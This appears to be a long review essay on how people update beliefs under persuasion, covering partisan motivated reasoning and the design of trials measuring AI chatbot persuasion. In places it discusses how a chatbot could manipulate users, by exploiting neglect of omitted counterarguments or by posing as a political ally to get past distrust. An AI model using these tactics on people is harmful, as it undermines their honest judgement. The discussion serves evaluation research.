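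Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested how people weigh a source against an argument. After exclusions, 232 professionals read exchanges in which one employee advised another, and judged before and after how likely the second was to follow the advice. A reliable adviser raised the judgement by about 21 points more than an unreliable one, and a strong argument by about 19 points more than a weak one. Adding "edited by ChatGPT" to the sign-off lowered the judgement by about 7 points but didn't detectably change how much weight readers gave to the adviser or the argument. The participants were predicting someone else's reaction, so the study is only indirect evidence about their own beliefs. Still, it suggests that a trial that conceals whether the persuader is an AI may overstate how persuasive a labelled AI would be.

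### When two Bayesians move apart

People who doubt a source change their beliefs less in response to it. Doubt alone doesn't explain why two people who see the same evidence would move in opposite directions, which psychologists long treated as proof of irrationality. In the best-known case, published by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents became less convinced.

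Jern and colleagues show that people who follow Bayes' rule exactly can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In their example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. Bob holds the opposite view on both questions. Both assume that studies find the truth 90% of the time when the expert consensus is right, but come out at random when it is wrong, because researchers' expectations then pull against the facts. Contradictory results are more likely when studies come out at random, so when Alice sees one study on each side, she takes this as a sign that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks most experts doubt that the death penalty deters crime, she becomes more confident that it does. On these assumptions, Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

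Alice and Bob diverge because the evidence they see is mixed. If they see only the study that finds no deterrence, both fall, Alice to about 67% and Bob to about 7%. This matters for AI persuasion because a chatbot arguing one side of a question is more like a single study than a balanced pair.

A single piece of evidence can also move people in opposite directions if they disagree about what it means. Jern and colleagues discuss a 1991 experiment in which people read about a breakdown at a nuclear plant that the operators safely contained. Supporters of nuclear power became surer that it was safe, and opponents surer that it wasn't. The story is reassuring to someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable and judges a plant by whether it contains them, but alarming to someone who thinks a safe plant has no breakdowns.

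Jern and colleagues prove that people must all move in the same direction if they agree on how the evidence comes about and their background beliefs bear on it only through the claim itself. People can move apart only if some other belief, about the experts or about what safety looks like, changes what the evidence means. Jern and colleagues also filled in such set-ups with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each type, and between 5% and 12% of the trials produced divergence.

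It is less certain that real people diverge for these reasons. Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a chart showing how common four diseases were, followed by two contradictory test results. In one version, a Bayesian should have become surer of the initial diagnosis, because one of the two results pointed to a very rare disease and was probably an error. When a question first reminded participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results should have cancelled out. Without the reminder, participants most often became less sure. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support", which seems fair, because people did respond to the priors they had been given but many didn't respond as the theory required.

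### Opposed groups usually move the same way

The evidence collected by Coppock suggests that average persuasive effects rarely hide large movements in opposite directions. In one experiment, people read a long, partisan newspaper article with little evidence, in which Senator Rand Paul proposed replacing the US tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. Among about 1,000 online workers, Democrats and Republicans who hadn't read it differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale. In a separate sample of policy professionals, the gap was about 2.5 points. In both samples, both parties moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and a point.

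Different groups generally move in parallel when they receive the same information. Coppock (2016), a dissertation covering 20 experiments, found no group, whether defined by demographics or prior attitude, that moved away from the information it received. The 2022 book that grew out of this work calls such backlash "rare to nonexistent". Baxter-King et al. (2025) found that information moved the parties in parallel when it worked at all, but that endorsements could polarise them, depending on how people felt about the endorser. Coppock also excludes group cues from the claim about parallel movement.

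Coppock distinguishes a strong form of the thesis, in which everyone moves by exactly the same amount, from a weak form, in which nobody moves away from the message's position. The strong form is easy to refute, because a large enough experiment will detect a difference in effects, such as 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. The weak form has held up well, at least for group averages, but a group's average can move toward the message while some of its members move away.

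The odds form predicts roughly parallel movement for groups that aren't too extreme. A message with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves a group at 30% up by 9.1 points and a group at 70% up by 7.8, a difference few surveys could detect. But Coppock rejects the inference from parallel movement to the conclusion that people are Bayesians, because Bayes' rule puts no limit on what likelihood ratio a person may hold. As the climate sceptic illustrates, any change of belief, in any direction, is compatible with the rule, so a Bayesian could also have explained the parties moving apart. Coppock concludes only that if people are Bayesians, their likelihood ratios are similar.

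When two groups move in parallel, the gap between them stays the same. Most of this evidence comes from fixed texts, but a chatbot chooses different arguments for different people. Equal movement by Democrats and Republicans could therefore mean that they respond to evidence alike, or that the AI found better-suited arguments for whichever group was harder to move.

### An audience that knows what is coming

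Bayes' rule imposes one firm constraint, on the average of a person's possible future beliefs. Suppose someone who thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true is about to hear an AI argue for it. They think the AI has an 80% chance of making a strong case if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Otherwise, the case will be weak.

- A strong case has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, and takes them to 66.7%. They expect one with 60% probability.
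- A weak case has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, or one third, and takes them to 25%. They expect one with 40% probability.

The average is 0.6 × 66.7 + 0.4 × 25 = 50, which equals the prior. This holds for other numbers too, because multiplying the probability of each message by the belief it would produce gives the joint probability of that message and the claim, and adding these up over all messages gives the prior.

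Little (2023) points out in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that if you expect a conversation to leave you more convinced, you should be more convinced already. A person who knows which side the AI will argue, and how good its case is likely to be, should therefore not move towards that side on average. Strong arguments should move them somewhat towards it, and arguments weaker than they expected should move them away.

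A persuader can change what people do without changing their average belief. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the result honestly. To maximize convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The result is incriminating 60% of the time, which raises the judge's belief to exactly 50% and leads to a conviction. The rest of the time, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent. The conviction rate rises from zero to 60%, while the judge's average belief stays at 30%. A benchmark would therefore record a very large effect if it counted verdicts but no effect if it averaged beliefs.

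The constraint applies to what the listener expects, and an experiment's results can differ from that. If the claim in the first example is true, strong cases will appear 80% of the time, and the average listener will end at about 58%. An AI that argues the correct side of one question can therefore move a perfectly rational audience about eight points toward that side. If it argued the false side, the same audience would move about eight points away from that side. If a trial assigns the AI's side at random, these effects should cancel out, as long as the audience has a realistic idea of how good each side's case will be.

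Existing results come close to testing this but don't settle it. Scaling Laws reports that opposition voters shifted by 3 to 10 points in experiments where chatbots campaigned for candidates. But if both camps are overconfident, sound evidence should lower the confidence of both opponents and supporters on average. Only a figure that includes supporters, with the AI arguing each side equally often, would show a pull towards whichever side the AI argues.

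Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that the constraint is too strict as a standard of good reasoning. Dorst agrees that the standard theory forbids people to predict which way their opinions will shift, but points out that people do this all the time and concludes that some predictable shifts are rational. On that view, a persuader's steady gains wouldn't by themselves show that the audience had reasoned badly.

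### Why people move anyway

People may not expect the case to be so good. Someone who has heard only weak arguments for a higher minimum wage, and then hears a dozen relevant facts from a chatbot, has learned something and should move. If surprise explains the effect, the effect should wear off as people discover that an AI can argue well for almost anything, because a good case from it then carries little information. If they expect a strong case with 95% probability when a claim is true and 90% when it is false, hearing one raises their belief from 50% to only 51.4%.

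Evaluators could look for this by asking participants beforehand how convincing they expect the AI to be, and by comparing their first conversations with later ones. The comparison needs no new kind of experiment, because participants in the trials of AI against expert humans averaged nearly three conversations each. It requires care, though, because the topics and persuaders also change between conversations.

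Another possibility is selection neglect, or treating a chosen sample of evidence as if it were a fair one. When a persuader presents only one side's arguments, people should allow for what was left out, but they may not. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this with a non-political task. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants were asked to estimate their average. Participants first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on their side of 100, adding others at random if there were fewer than three.

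Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The visible numbers average 130, but the two missing ones must be below 100 and have an expected value of 70 each, so the right estimate is 110. Participants knew the rule and had passed a test on it, but many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. Among those with a stable way of answering, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all, which suggests that participants either thought of the missing numbers or didn't.

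Two variations support that reading. When Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, neglect increased, although the missing ones were no harder to work out. When a line on the screen reminded participants of the numbers they couldn't see, neglect fell by about half.

People also neglect selection when the source has something to gain. In Little's simplest model of checkable evidence, a speaker can reveal a fact or keep quiet but can't fake one. Listeners should then treat silence as bad news, since anyone with good news would have shared it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game like this in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Brundage, Little and You (2022), in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*,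 review the political evidence and conclude that many people treat what they happen to see as representative. Little suggests this is one reason partisan television can shift its viewers' beliefs on average over long periods, which the constraint would otherwise rule out.

A chatbot that argues one side with accurate facts can easily exploit people's neglect of missing arguments, since checking each fact won't reveal what was left out. To test this, a study could adapt Enke's reminder by showing half the participants a note during the conversation with the question "What would the other side say?" If the chatbot persuades those participants less, neglect explains part of its effect. A general warning about the chatbot's bias may do less, because it doesn't bring any particular missing argument to mind. One takeaway listed for the Scaling Laws episode is also that people ignore warnings about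 bias but respond to compelling factual arguments.

Finally, participants' answers may not express their beliefs, in which case the constraint doesn't apply. Participants may be giving the answer they think the researcher wants, or the conversation may have changed which values they were thinking about rather than what they believe is true. This problem can affect even factual questions. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) observes that Democrats and Republicans often claim to hold different beliefs about matters such as whether the economy is growing, but people can make such claims in a survey to show support for their own side.

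Asking people again later helps somewhat to distinguish real belief change from politeness. Rand says the effect in the first conspiracy study was as large after two months as on the day, which politeness towards a researcher is unlikely to produce. In the expert-human trials, most of the effect faded. This is harder to interpret, because people also forget evidence that really changed their minds.

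## Partisan identity: telling bias apart from different priors

People who slant a survey answer to support their party keep the same beliefs. Partisan motivated reasoning is more serious because loyalty changes the belief itself. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) describes motivated reasoning as an unconscious bias that pulls beliefs away from accuracy and towards a conclusion the person favours for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A partisan might favour a conclusion to show loyalty or to think well of their own side.

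Carelessness and bad arithmetic don't count as partisan bias, since neither favours a particular conclusion. Williams notes that many researchers who believe in partisan bias consider it useful to the people who have it. Voters gain little from being well informed about politics, while agreeing with their own side can bring emotional, social and even material benefits.

*The Fake News Effect*, by the economist Michael Thaler, expresses the idea by adding a term to Bayes' rule. In simplified form:

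log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ stand for how much the person would like the claim to be true or false, respectively, and φ (phi) is how strongly such wishes influence their beliefs. If φ is zero, the last term vanishes and leaves Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the person responds as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for whatever they would like to be true.

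Suppose someone thinks a claim that embarrasses their party is 50% likely to be true, then hears an argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 2. Under Bayes' rule, their belief should rise to 66.7%. If their wish that the claim were false multiplies the odds by 0.6, the combined factor is 1.2 and their belief rises only to 54.5%. But someone with the same prior and no such wish would also end at 54.5% if they found the argument weak and gave it a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so an evaluator who sees only the ratings can't tell the two apart.

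### The classic inference and its weak step

The usual argument for partisan bias runs as follows:

1. Supporters of two parties receive identical information.
2. Each side judges it more favourably when its conclusion suits their party.
3. Since the information is the same, the difference must come from the people.
4. The two groups differ in which conclusion they want to reach.
5. Therefore, what they want has distorted their judgement.

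There is plenty of evidence for the second step. Williams cites a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues that covered 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found bias among both Democrats and Republicans. Ditto and colleagues later defended that work in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), explaining that they included only studies in which both liberals and conservatives made the judgements. This guards against mistaking a peculiarity of one side for a general bias.

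Williams describes several of the experiments. In the death-penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, and in a 2006 experiment by Taber and Lodge, people rated a study that supported their political views more highly than an otherwise identical study that opposed them. Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that people's judgments of the same protest, such as whether the protesters were obstructing pedestrians, depended on whether people thought the protest was against abortion or for gay rights. In a 2017 experiment by Kahan and colleagues, people who could correctly interpret figures about a skin cream did worse when the same figures challenged their views on gun control.

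The fourth step is the weak one, because the groups differ in more than their wishes. People who want the death penalty to deter crime mostly believe already that it does. Reversing a study's conclusion therefore changes both how welcome it is and how surprising it is, and a surprising result from a source of unknown quality is a reason to doubt the source. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this objection to two standard designs:

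- **Outcome switching:** researchers describe the same methods but reverse the conclusion.
- **Party cues:** researchers present the same information but change which party endorses it.

They argue that both designs often violate an assumption called excludability. An experiment can measure the effect of a motive only if assignment to a group affects people's answers through that motive alone. A party endorsement may stir loyalty, but people also learn from it that politicians they trust have looked at the policy and liked it.

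Critics have similar explanations for the other results. Someone who thinks their own side behaves better will expect its protesters to behave better too. For the skin cream result, critics point out that people find it hard to judge the logic of any argument whose conclusion they disbelieve, even a conclusion with no partisan stakes, such as "Mice are insects."

When a message backfires, the cause may be bias or different priors. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, discuss an experiment in which Republicans read one of eight messages from a former congressman in favour of government action on climate change. No message raised their support, and three lowered it. Defensiveness could explain this result, but so could the Republicans' prior beliefs about the speaker. If a listener believes that a speaker is well informed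 and wants the opposite of what the listener wants, it makes sense to do the opposite of what the speaker advises.

Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem. They explain that it matters in practice because persuading someone who resists out of loyalty requires changing or satisfying that motive, while persuading someone who resists out of distrust requires evidence or a messenger they find credible.

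### Designs that do better

Thaler's solution was to give people news from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. Participants answered factual questions, such as what the US murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came from one of two sources chosen at random, one always right and one always wrong, and participants judged which source had sent it.

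Participants considered "above" and "below" equally likely to be true, so either message was equally likely to come from either source. Neither message should have changed their trust, no matter what they believed about crime or which media they followed. Yet they rated a message 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was lower than for messages that suited their party and higher than for those that didn't.

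Participants gave messages an average 57% chance of being true, so the two kinds of news received about 62% and 53%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 1.45. As a rough calculation, suppose a bias of that size also applied to an ordinary argument with a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose too that half of the bias strengthened arguments that suit a person's party and half weakened those that don't. A person at 50% would then move up about 21 points if the argument suited their party and 12 if it didn't. The gap is substantial, but both people move towards the argument, which fits the finding that opposed groups usually move the same way.

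Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used another property of Bayes' rule, that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. Suppose a voter is undecided about a ballot measure. An endorsement from their own party doubles the odds that the measure is good, and a reason against it halves them, so the voter ends at 50% in either order. Now suppose the voter wants their party to be right. If they see the endorsement first, they may dismiss the reason against the measure. If they do this half the time, they end at about 58% on average. If they see the reason first, they don't yet know that it is bad news for their party and are more likely to take it into account.

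Little and Nunnari tested this with 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and six real ballot measures, including one on ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as backed by either. Participants' support was about 12 points higher when politicians from their own party endorsed a measure than when politicians from the other party did. It was about 5 points higher when they saw a reason for the measure rather than a reason against it. But endorsements didn't matter more when they came first. The estimated difference in their effect was slightly negative, and the confidence interval excluded an increase much above one point.

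The same participants did show the classic pattern, rating the quality of a reason about 10 points higher when it agreed with their initial view. A researcher using the older method would have found partisan bias in this sample, while the stricter test found none.

A second study, also with 1,500 people, left out the parties and had participants write an argument for or against each measure, with a bonus for persuasive writing. Those assigned to argue in favour ended about 7 points more supportive than those assigned to argue against, even when they learned their side only after reading the information. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 5 points larger. Little and Nunnari conclude that being in an argument may distort thinking more than partisanship does.

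These results don't necessarily contradict Thaler's. Little and Nunnari chose measures without a fixed partisan meaning so that they could vary the endorsements. Thaler asked about crime, guns, refugees and racial discrimination, on which each party has an established position to protect. Motivated reasoning may be common on subjects like these and rare on a new question about voting rules. The order test is hardest to run on the topics where bias is most likely, which is a problem for evaluators.

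Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to report what they really think, so it should reduce answers given only to support a party but leave sincere disagreement in place. Thaler's participants raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus by judging the news accurately, and their answers still showed a partisan gap. If payment does shrink a gap, the result is ambiguous, because some people may have stopped answering in support of their party while others became more attentive.

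Other evidence suggests that partisan bias has limits. During Partygate, the scandal over gatherings in British government offices during Covid lockdowns, a damaging video came out unexpectedly while a national survey was under way. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) found that even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower afterwards, and argues that bias shrinks when the misconduct is severe, the evidence clear and the responsibility obvious. The party's supporters may still have reacted less than they should have.

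In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) report two experiments in which people relied less on party endorsements when they had information about the policy itself. This would be expected if people use endorsements in place of missing information. Effortful thinking alone did not reduce their reliance on endorsements.

### What defenders of motivated reasoning reply

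Defenders reply to the point about priors that wishful thinking may have produced them in the first place. Williams attributes this reply to the psychologist Keith Stanovich and objects that the experiments don't show where people's beliefs came from. Little and Nunnari argue that if a motive affected only someone's starting belief, that person would respond to all later evidence exactly as a sincere believer would, so almost no study design could detect the motive. They add that this kind of bias does less lasting harm, because enough shared evidence would eventually bring the two sides into agreement.

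Another reply comes from *Proof of ideologically motivated reasoning*, a Cultural Cognition Project blog post about an experiment that touched on abortion and gay rights. It argues that researchers don't need to know how strongly each side feels, because if both sides skew their assessment of the evidence to the same degree towards the answer that suits them, that is good evidence of motivated reasoning on both. But equally firm priors on the two sides would produce the same symmetry.

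Williams accepts most of the criticism but still defends the theory of partisan bias, arguing that a theory should be judged by how much it explains as well as by whether a rival can fit the same data. In this account, people who join a party take on its interests and act something like unpaid press secretaries, looking for the best case for their side without noticing. This could explain why partisans often favour beliefs that distress them, which a theory that people believe what comforts them can't explain. For example, an opposition supporter might dread an economic collapse and still insist that one is coming.

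Little and Nunnari's second study fits this account well, since people's beliefs shifted when they had a side to defend. But the researchers assigned the sides at random and didn't mention parties, so the study supports the proposed mechanism without showing that party membership is enough to trigger it.

Little points out in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* that what people believe about a favoured politician depends on what they believe about the newspapers that report on that politician. A loyal supporter can therefore protect their view of the politician by distorting their view of the newspapers. Researchers should measure trust in a newspaper before it publishes a damaging story, because adjusting for trust measured afterwards may remove the bias they are looking for.

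Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, distinguish two effects of political motives on voters. Divergence means that voters with different preferences hold different beliefs. Desensitisation means that their beliefs respond less to how well a politician performs. Tests of persuasion need to measure desensitisation, because two groups can hold very different beliefs and still respond equally to a good argument. An evaluator could do this by varying the strength of the evidence an AI presents and checking whether one party's supporters change their answers less in response.

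### Chatbots and the other side's candidate

The best-known test of AI persuasion across party lines is the set of election experiments that Lin and colleagues ran in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief conversations moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. These shifts, the 3 to 10 points among opposition voters mentioned earlier, are often larger than the effects of television advertising (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*).

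The experiments refute the idea that partisans don't listen to the other side. They provide much less evidence on whether partisans discount what they hear. In an election, a voter's party, prior opinion of the candidates and trust in each campaign's claims all favour the same candidate, so dividing people into supporters and opponents divides them on all three. Supporters also have less room to move towards their own candidate, so comparing them with opponents doesn't isolate the effect of loyalty.

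Left-wing and right-wing voters may not have heard equally good arguments. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that chatbots make less reliable factual claims when they support right-wing positions. A left-wing voter talking to a chatbot that backs a right-wing candidate may therefore hear more false claims than a right-wing voter talking to one that backs a left-wing candidate. If the left-wing voter's views change less, the reason could be partisan bias or sound judgement. Evaluators should check the accuracy of the claims in each direction before they compare the two groups.

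Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have made them more guarded than people who ask a chatbot about an election on their own initiative.

Changing someone's view of a candidate is also different from changing their party. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025), in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, confirm in survey and field experiments that typical campaign messages don't change party attachment. Only 12% of partisans imagined switching even when asked to imagine extraordinary events that favoured the other party, such as their own party causing an economic collapse. Evaluators can therefore treat party identity as fixed during a short conversation. They can't assign it at random, but they can vary how relevant it seems.

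### Warning people that the AI is on the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did this by changing what people believed about the AI's politics. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the three-round conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

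- a waiting screen with no information
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed
- the same partisan warning, plus true information linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, with a photograph of Altman beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 with the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 with the longer one, which is 28% less persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The longer warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned the belief entirely, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made no detectable difference, so people seem to have reacted to the side the AI was supposedly on rather than to the mention of bias.

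The 28% figure may be slightly too low. Everyone in the study talked to the AI, and the researchers had selected people who held the belief, so some of the 1.20-point drop could be regression to the mean. If answers would have fallen by 0.2 points without the conversation, the AI's effect was 1.0 points and the longer warning removed 0.34 of it, or 34%.

DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for the reason in the transcripts. People who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, because people who had just dismissed the source would probably have put in less effort.

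However, a Bayesian who learned that a source was less reliable would also have moved less. In the earlier example, the speaker has an even chance of being reliable, and hearing the assertion takes a listener from 50% to 70%. If a warning first lowers the chance that the speaker is reliable to 36%, the listener moves only to 64.4%, which is 28% less movement even though the listener has no party loyalty.

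Some other results seem to fit distrust better than loyalty. The warning worked about as well when the misconception went against the participant's own party line, as with Republicans who favoured rent control. It was also not clearly more effective on strong partisans or on people who intensely disliked the other party. But these comparisons are imprecise. The longer warning's effect was 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.086. The standard error for a difference in effects between two equal halves of the sample would be about twice as large, so the warning could have worked considerably better on strong partisans without the study detecting it.

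The extra arguing also has more than one possible explanation. The warning may have made participants suspicious, and it needn't be irrational to question a source harder when you suspect it of trying to persuade you. Or the warning may have turned the conversation into a debate, and defending a position could itself have produced bias, as it did in Little and Nunnari's second study. This could happen in any persuasion trial where an AI argues against a participant's stated view, with or without a warning.

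Hostility may do something similar. *The Fairest Test*, a post by researchers who tested counterarguments tailored to each participant's concerns, reports that mild versions made people less certain of their views, while vitriolic ones drove them further from the other side. Distrust alone would explain people ignoring an abusive message, but not moving away from it, which takes something more, such as defensiveness or a belief that the speaker wishes them harm.

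### Is AI a more acceptable messenger?

An AI may have an advantage over a human messenger when people don't associate it with a party. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek in which people read arguments against their own position. Everyone read the same text, but some believed an AI had written it and others believed a person had. Those who believed it came from an AI were more receptive to it, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile to the other side. They saw AI as well informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

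Because the text stayed the same, the experiments isolate the effect of the label. But people can be willing to hear an argument without accepting it. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports a study that measured belief. All participants talked to ChatGPT about a false or unsupported political belief, and the researchers led them to think their partner was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The conversations made people less certain, and 29% reversed their position. Labelling the partner as a human expert increased the change, while labelling it as ChatGPT didn't.

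The two sets of results are compatible if an AI label gets opponents to listen but most of the persuasion comes from the argument. Any advantage of the label probably depends on people seeing AI as neutral, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings undermined that perception within about a minute. Even without a warning, Republicans in their study were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against them.

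The exceptions in Goel's study are also hard to interpret. The conversations reduced certainty in every belief associated with Democrats and in most of those associated with Republicans, but not in beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of Covid-19 vaccines. These two subjects may have mattered more to Republicans' identity. Republicans may also have already heard the counterarguments many times, or distrusted the scientists whose work ChatGPT cited.

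### What an evaluation must vary or record

To tell partisan bias apart from different priors, evaluators should record people's priors, their party attachment, where they think each party stands on the issue, and how much they trust the AI before the conversation. Then they can compare Democrats and Republicans who start with the same beliefs. Issues that cut across party lines are especially useful because some people's own views on them conflict with their party's.

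Measurements alone won't be enough, because partisans may differ in ways nobody thought to ask about. Merola says in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a test can succeed only if researchers manipulate the motive itself. The table shows some ways to approximate this in a trial of AI persuasion.

| Change to the trial | If only priors and trust matter | If party loyalty adds a bias |
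|---|---|---|
| Reveal the parties' positions before the conversation for some people and after it for others | Same final attitudes | Party positions matter more when people learn them first |
| Lower trust in the AI equally, for a partisan reason or a non-partisan one | Equal loss of persuasion | The partisan reason costs more |
| Ask for a median guess, then give uninformative news about it | Equal trust in welcome and unwelcome news | More trust in welcome news |

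The second row would improve on DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning, which may not have lowered trust as much as the partisan ones did. An evaluator could instead warn some participants that the AI relied on outdated figures, and adjust the wording in a pilot study until it and the partisan warning lowered trust equally.

Comparing persuasive effects between parties requires large samples. A trial that measures the average effect to within 1.5 points either way will measure the difference between two equally large parties only to within about 3. Narrowing that to 1.5 would require four times as many participants. A small trial that finds no difference between the parties is therefore weak evidence that party doesn't matter.

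Evaluators should also test an AI that appears to share the participant's politics, which DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't do. If distrust is what protects people from the other side's arguments, a chatbot posing as an ally could get past it, and a trial with a neutral label would underestimate how much the chatbot could change their minds.

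## Lazy or biased: does thinking harder reduce error or entrench it?

People who reason well can use that skill to find out what is true or to defend what their party believes. If people mainly use it to defend their party, careful thinkers should show larger partisan gaps, because they are better at finding fault with unwelcome evidence. If errors come mainly from not thinking, careful thinkers should be more accurate, whichever side a claim favours.

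Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, the best-known defender of the first view, argues that good reasoners gain as much as anyone else from agreeing with their own side. He expects this to distort their thinking only about the few facts that have come to signal which side a person is on. Democrats and Republicans don't disagree about whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and on questions like that Kahan also expects better reasoners to be more accurate.

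Pennycook and Rand defend the second view, that deliberate thought mostly corrects mistaken first impressions. This view has a long history in psychology. They mainly use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, people have to work out the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, when the two add up to $1.10. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In one study, 65% of people said 10 cents, although they could have found the error by checking their answer.

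### The gun-control problem

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 US adults a harder problem of the same kind. Participants saw the results of an invented study and had to say which conclusion the numbers supported. For some, the study tested a skin cream, and for others it tested a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these figures:

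| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. At a glance, though, gun control seems to increase crime, because 223 is much larger than the 75 beside it in the table and the 107 below it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that comparing 223 with either one gave the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the right answer without changing the arithmetic.

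Overall, 59% of participants got it wrong. Kahan and colleagues had also tested their numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, using word problems that included the bat and ball. Numeracy helped participants equally on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics, but on the gun ban problem it helped mainly when the right answer suited their side. In the researchers' statistical model, a highly numerate conservative Republican was 21 percentage points more likely than a less numerate one to get the right answer when the data showed that the ban increased crime, but 3 points more likely when they showed that it reduced crime. For liberal Democrats, the advantage was 32 points when the data showed a reduction in crime and 11 when they showed an increase.

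The partisan gap was therefore larger among more numerate people. Less numerate partisans were 25 points more likely to find the right answer when it suited them, compared with 45 points for highly numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to selective effort. In their account, a supporter of gun control who glances at the table above gets an unwelcome answer, checks it and, if numerate enough, discovers the mistake, while an opponent gets a welcome answer and stops. Kahan had earlier reported a similar pattern with the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which high scorers were more inclined than low scorers to credit evidence that suited their politics.

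The crucial result is the difference between the two gaps, estimated at 20 points, plus or minus 16, so the true difference could be as low as 4. People can also check evidence selectively for reasons other than loyalty. An accountant rechecks a total that looks wrong and accepts one that looks right. Someone who sincerely expects gun control to reduce crime has the same reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* examines how numeracy is supposed to widen the gap.

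One of Kahan and colleagues' own findings suggests that expectations matter. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime. The researchers hadn't predicted this. They suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban not to work.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the larger gap among numerate people. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The success is *I’ll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), a study of climate change risks with an Australian sample. The mixed results include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021).

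Counting studies this way isn't conclusive, because a small study can easily miss a difference between two gaps. Kahan and a co-author responded to early failed replications by arguing that detecting the effect takes a large sample representative of ordinary Americans. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project website, questions whether one claimed failure was a convincing replication.

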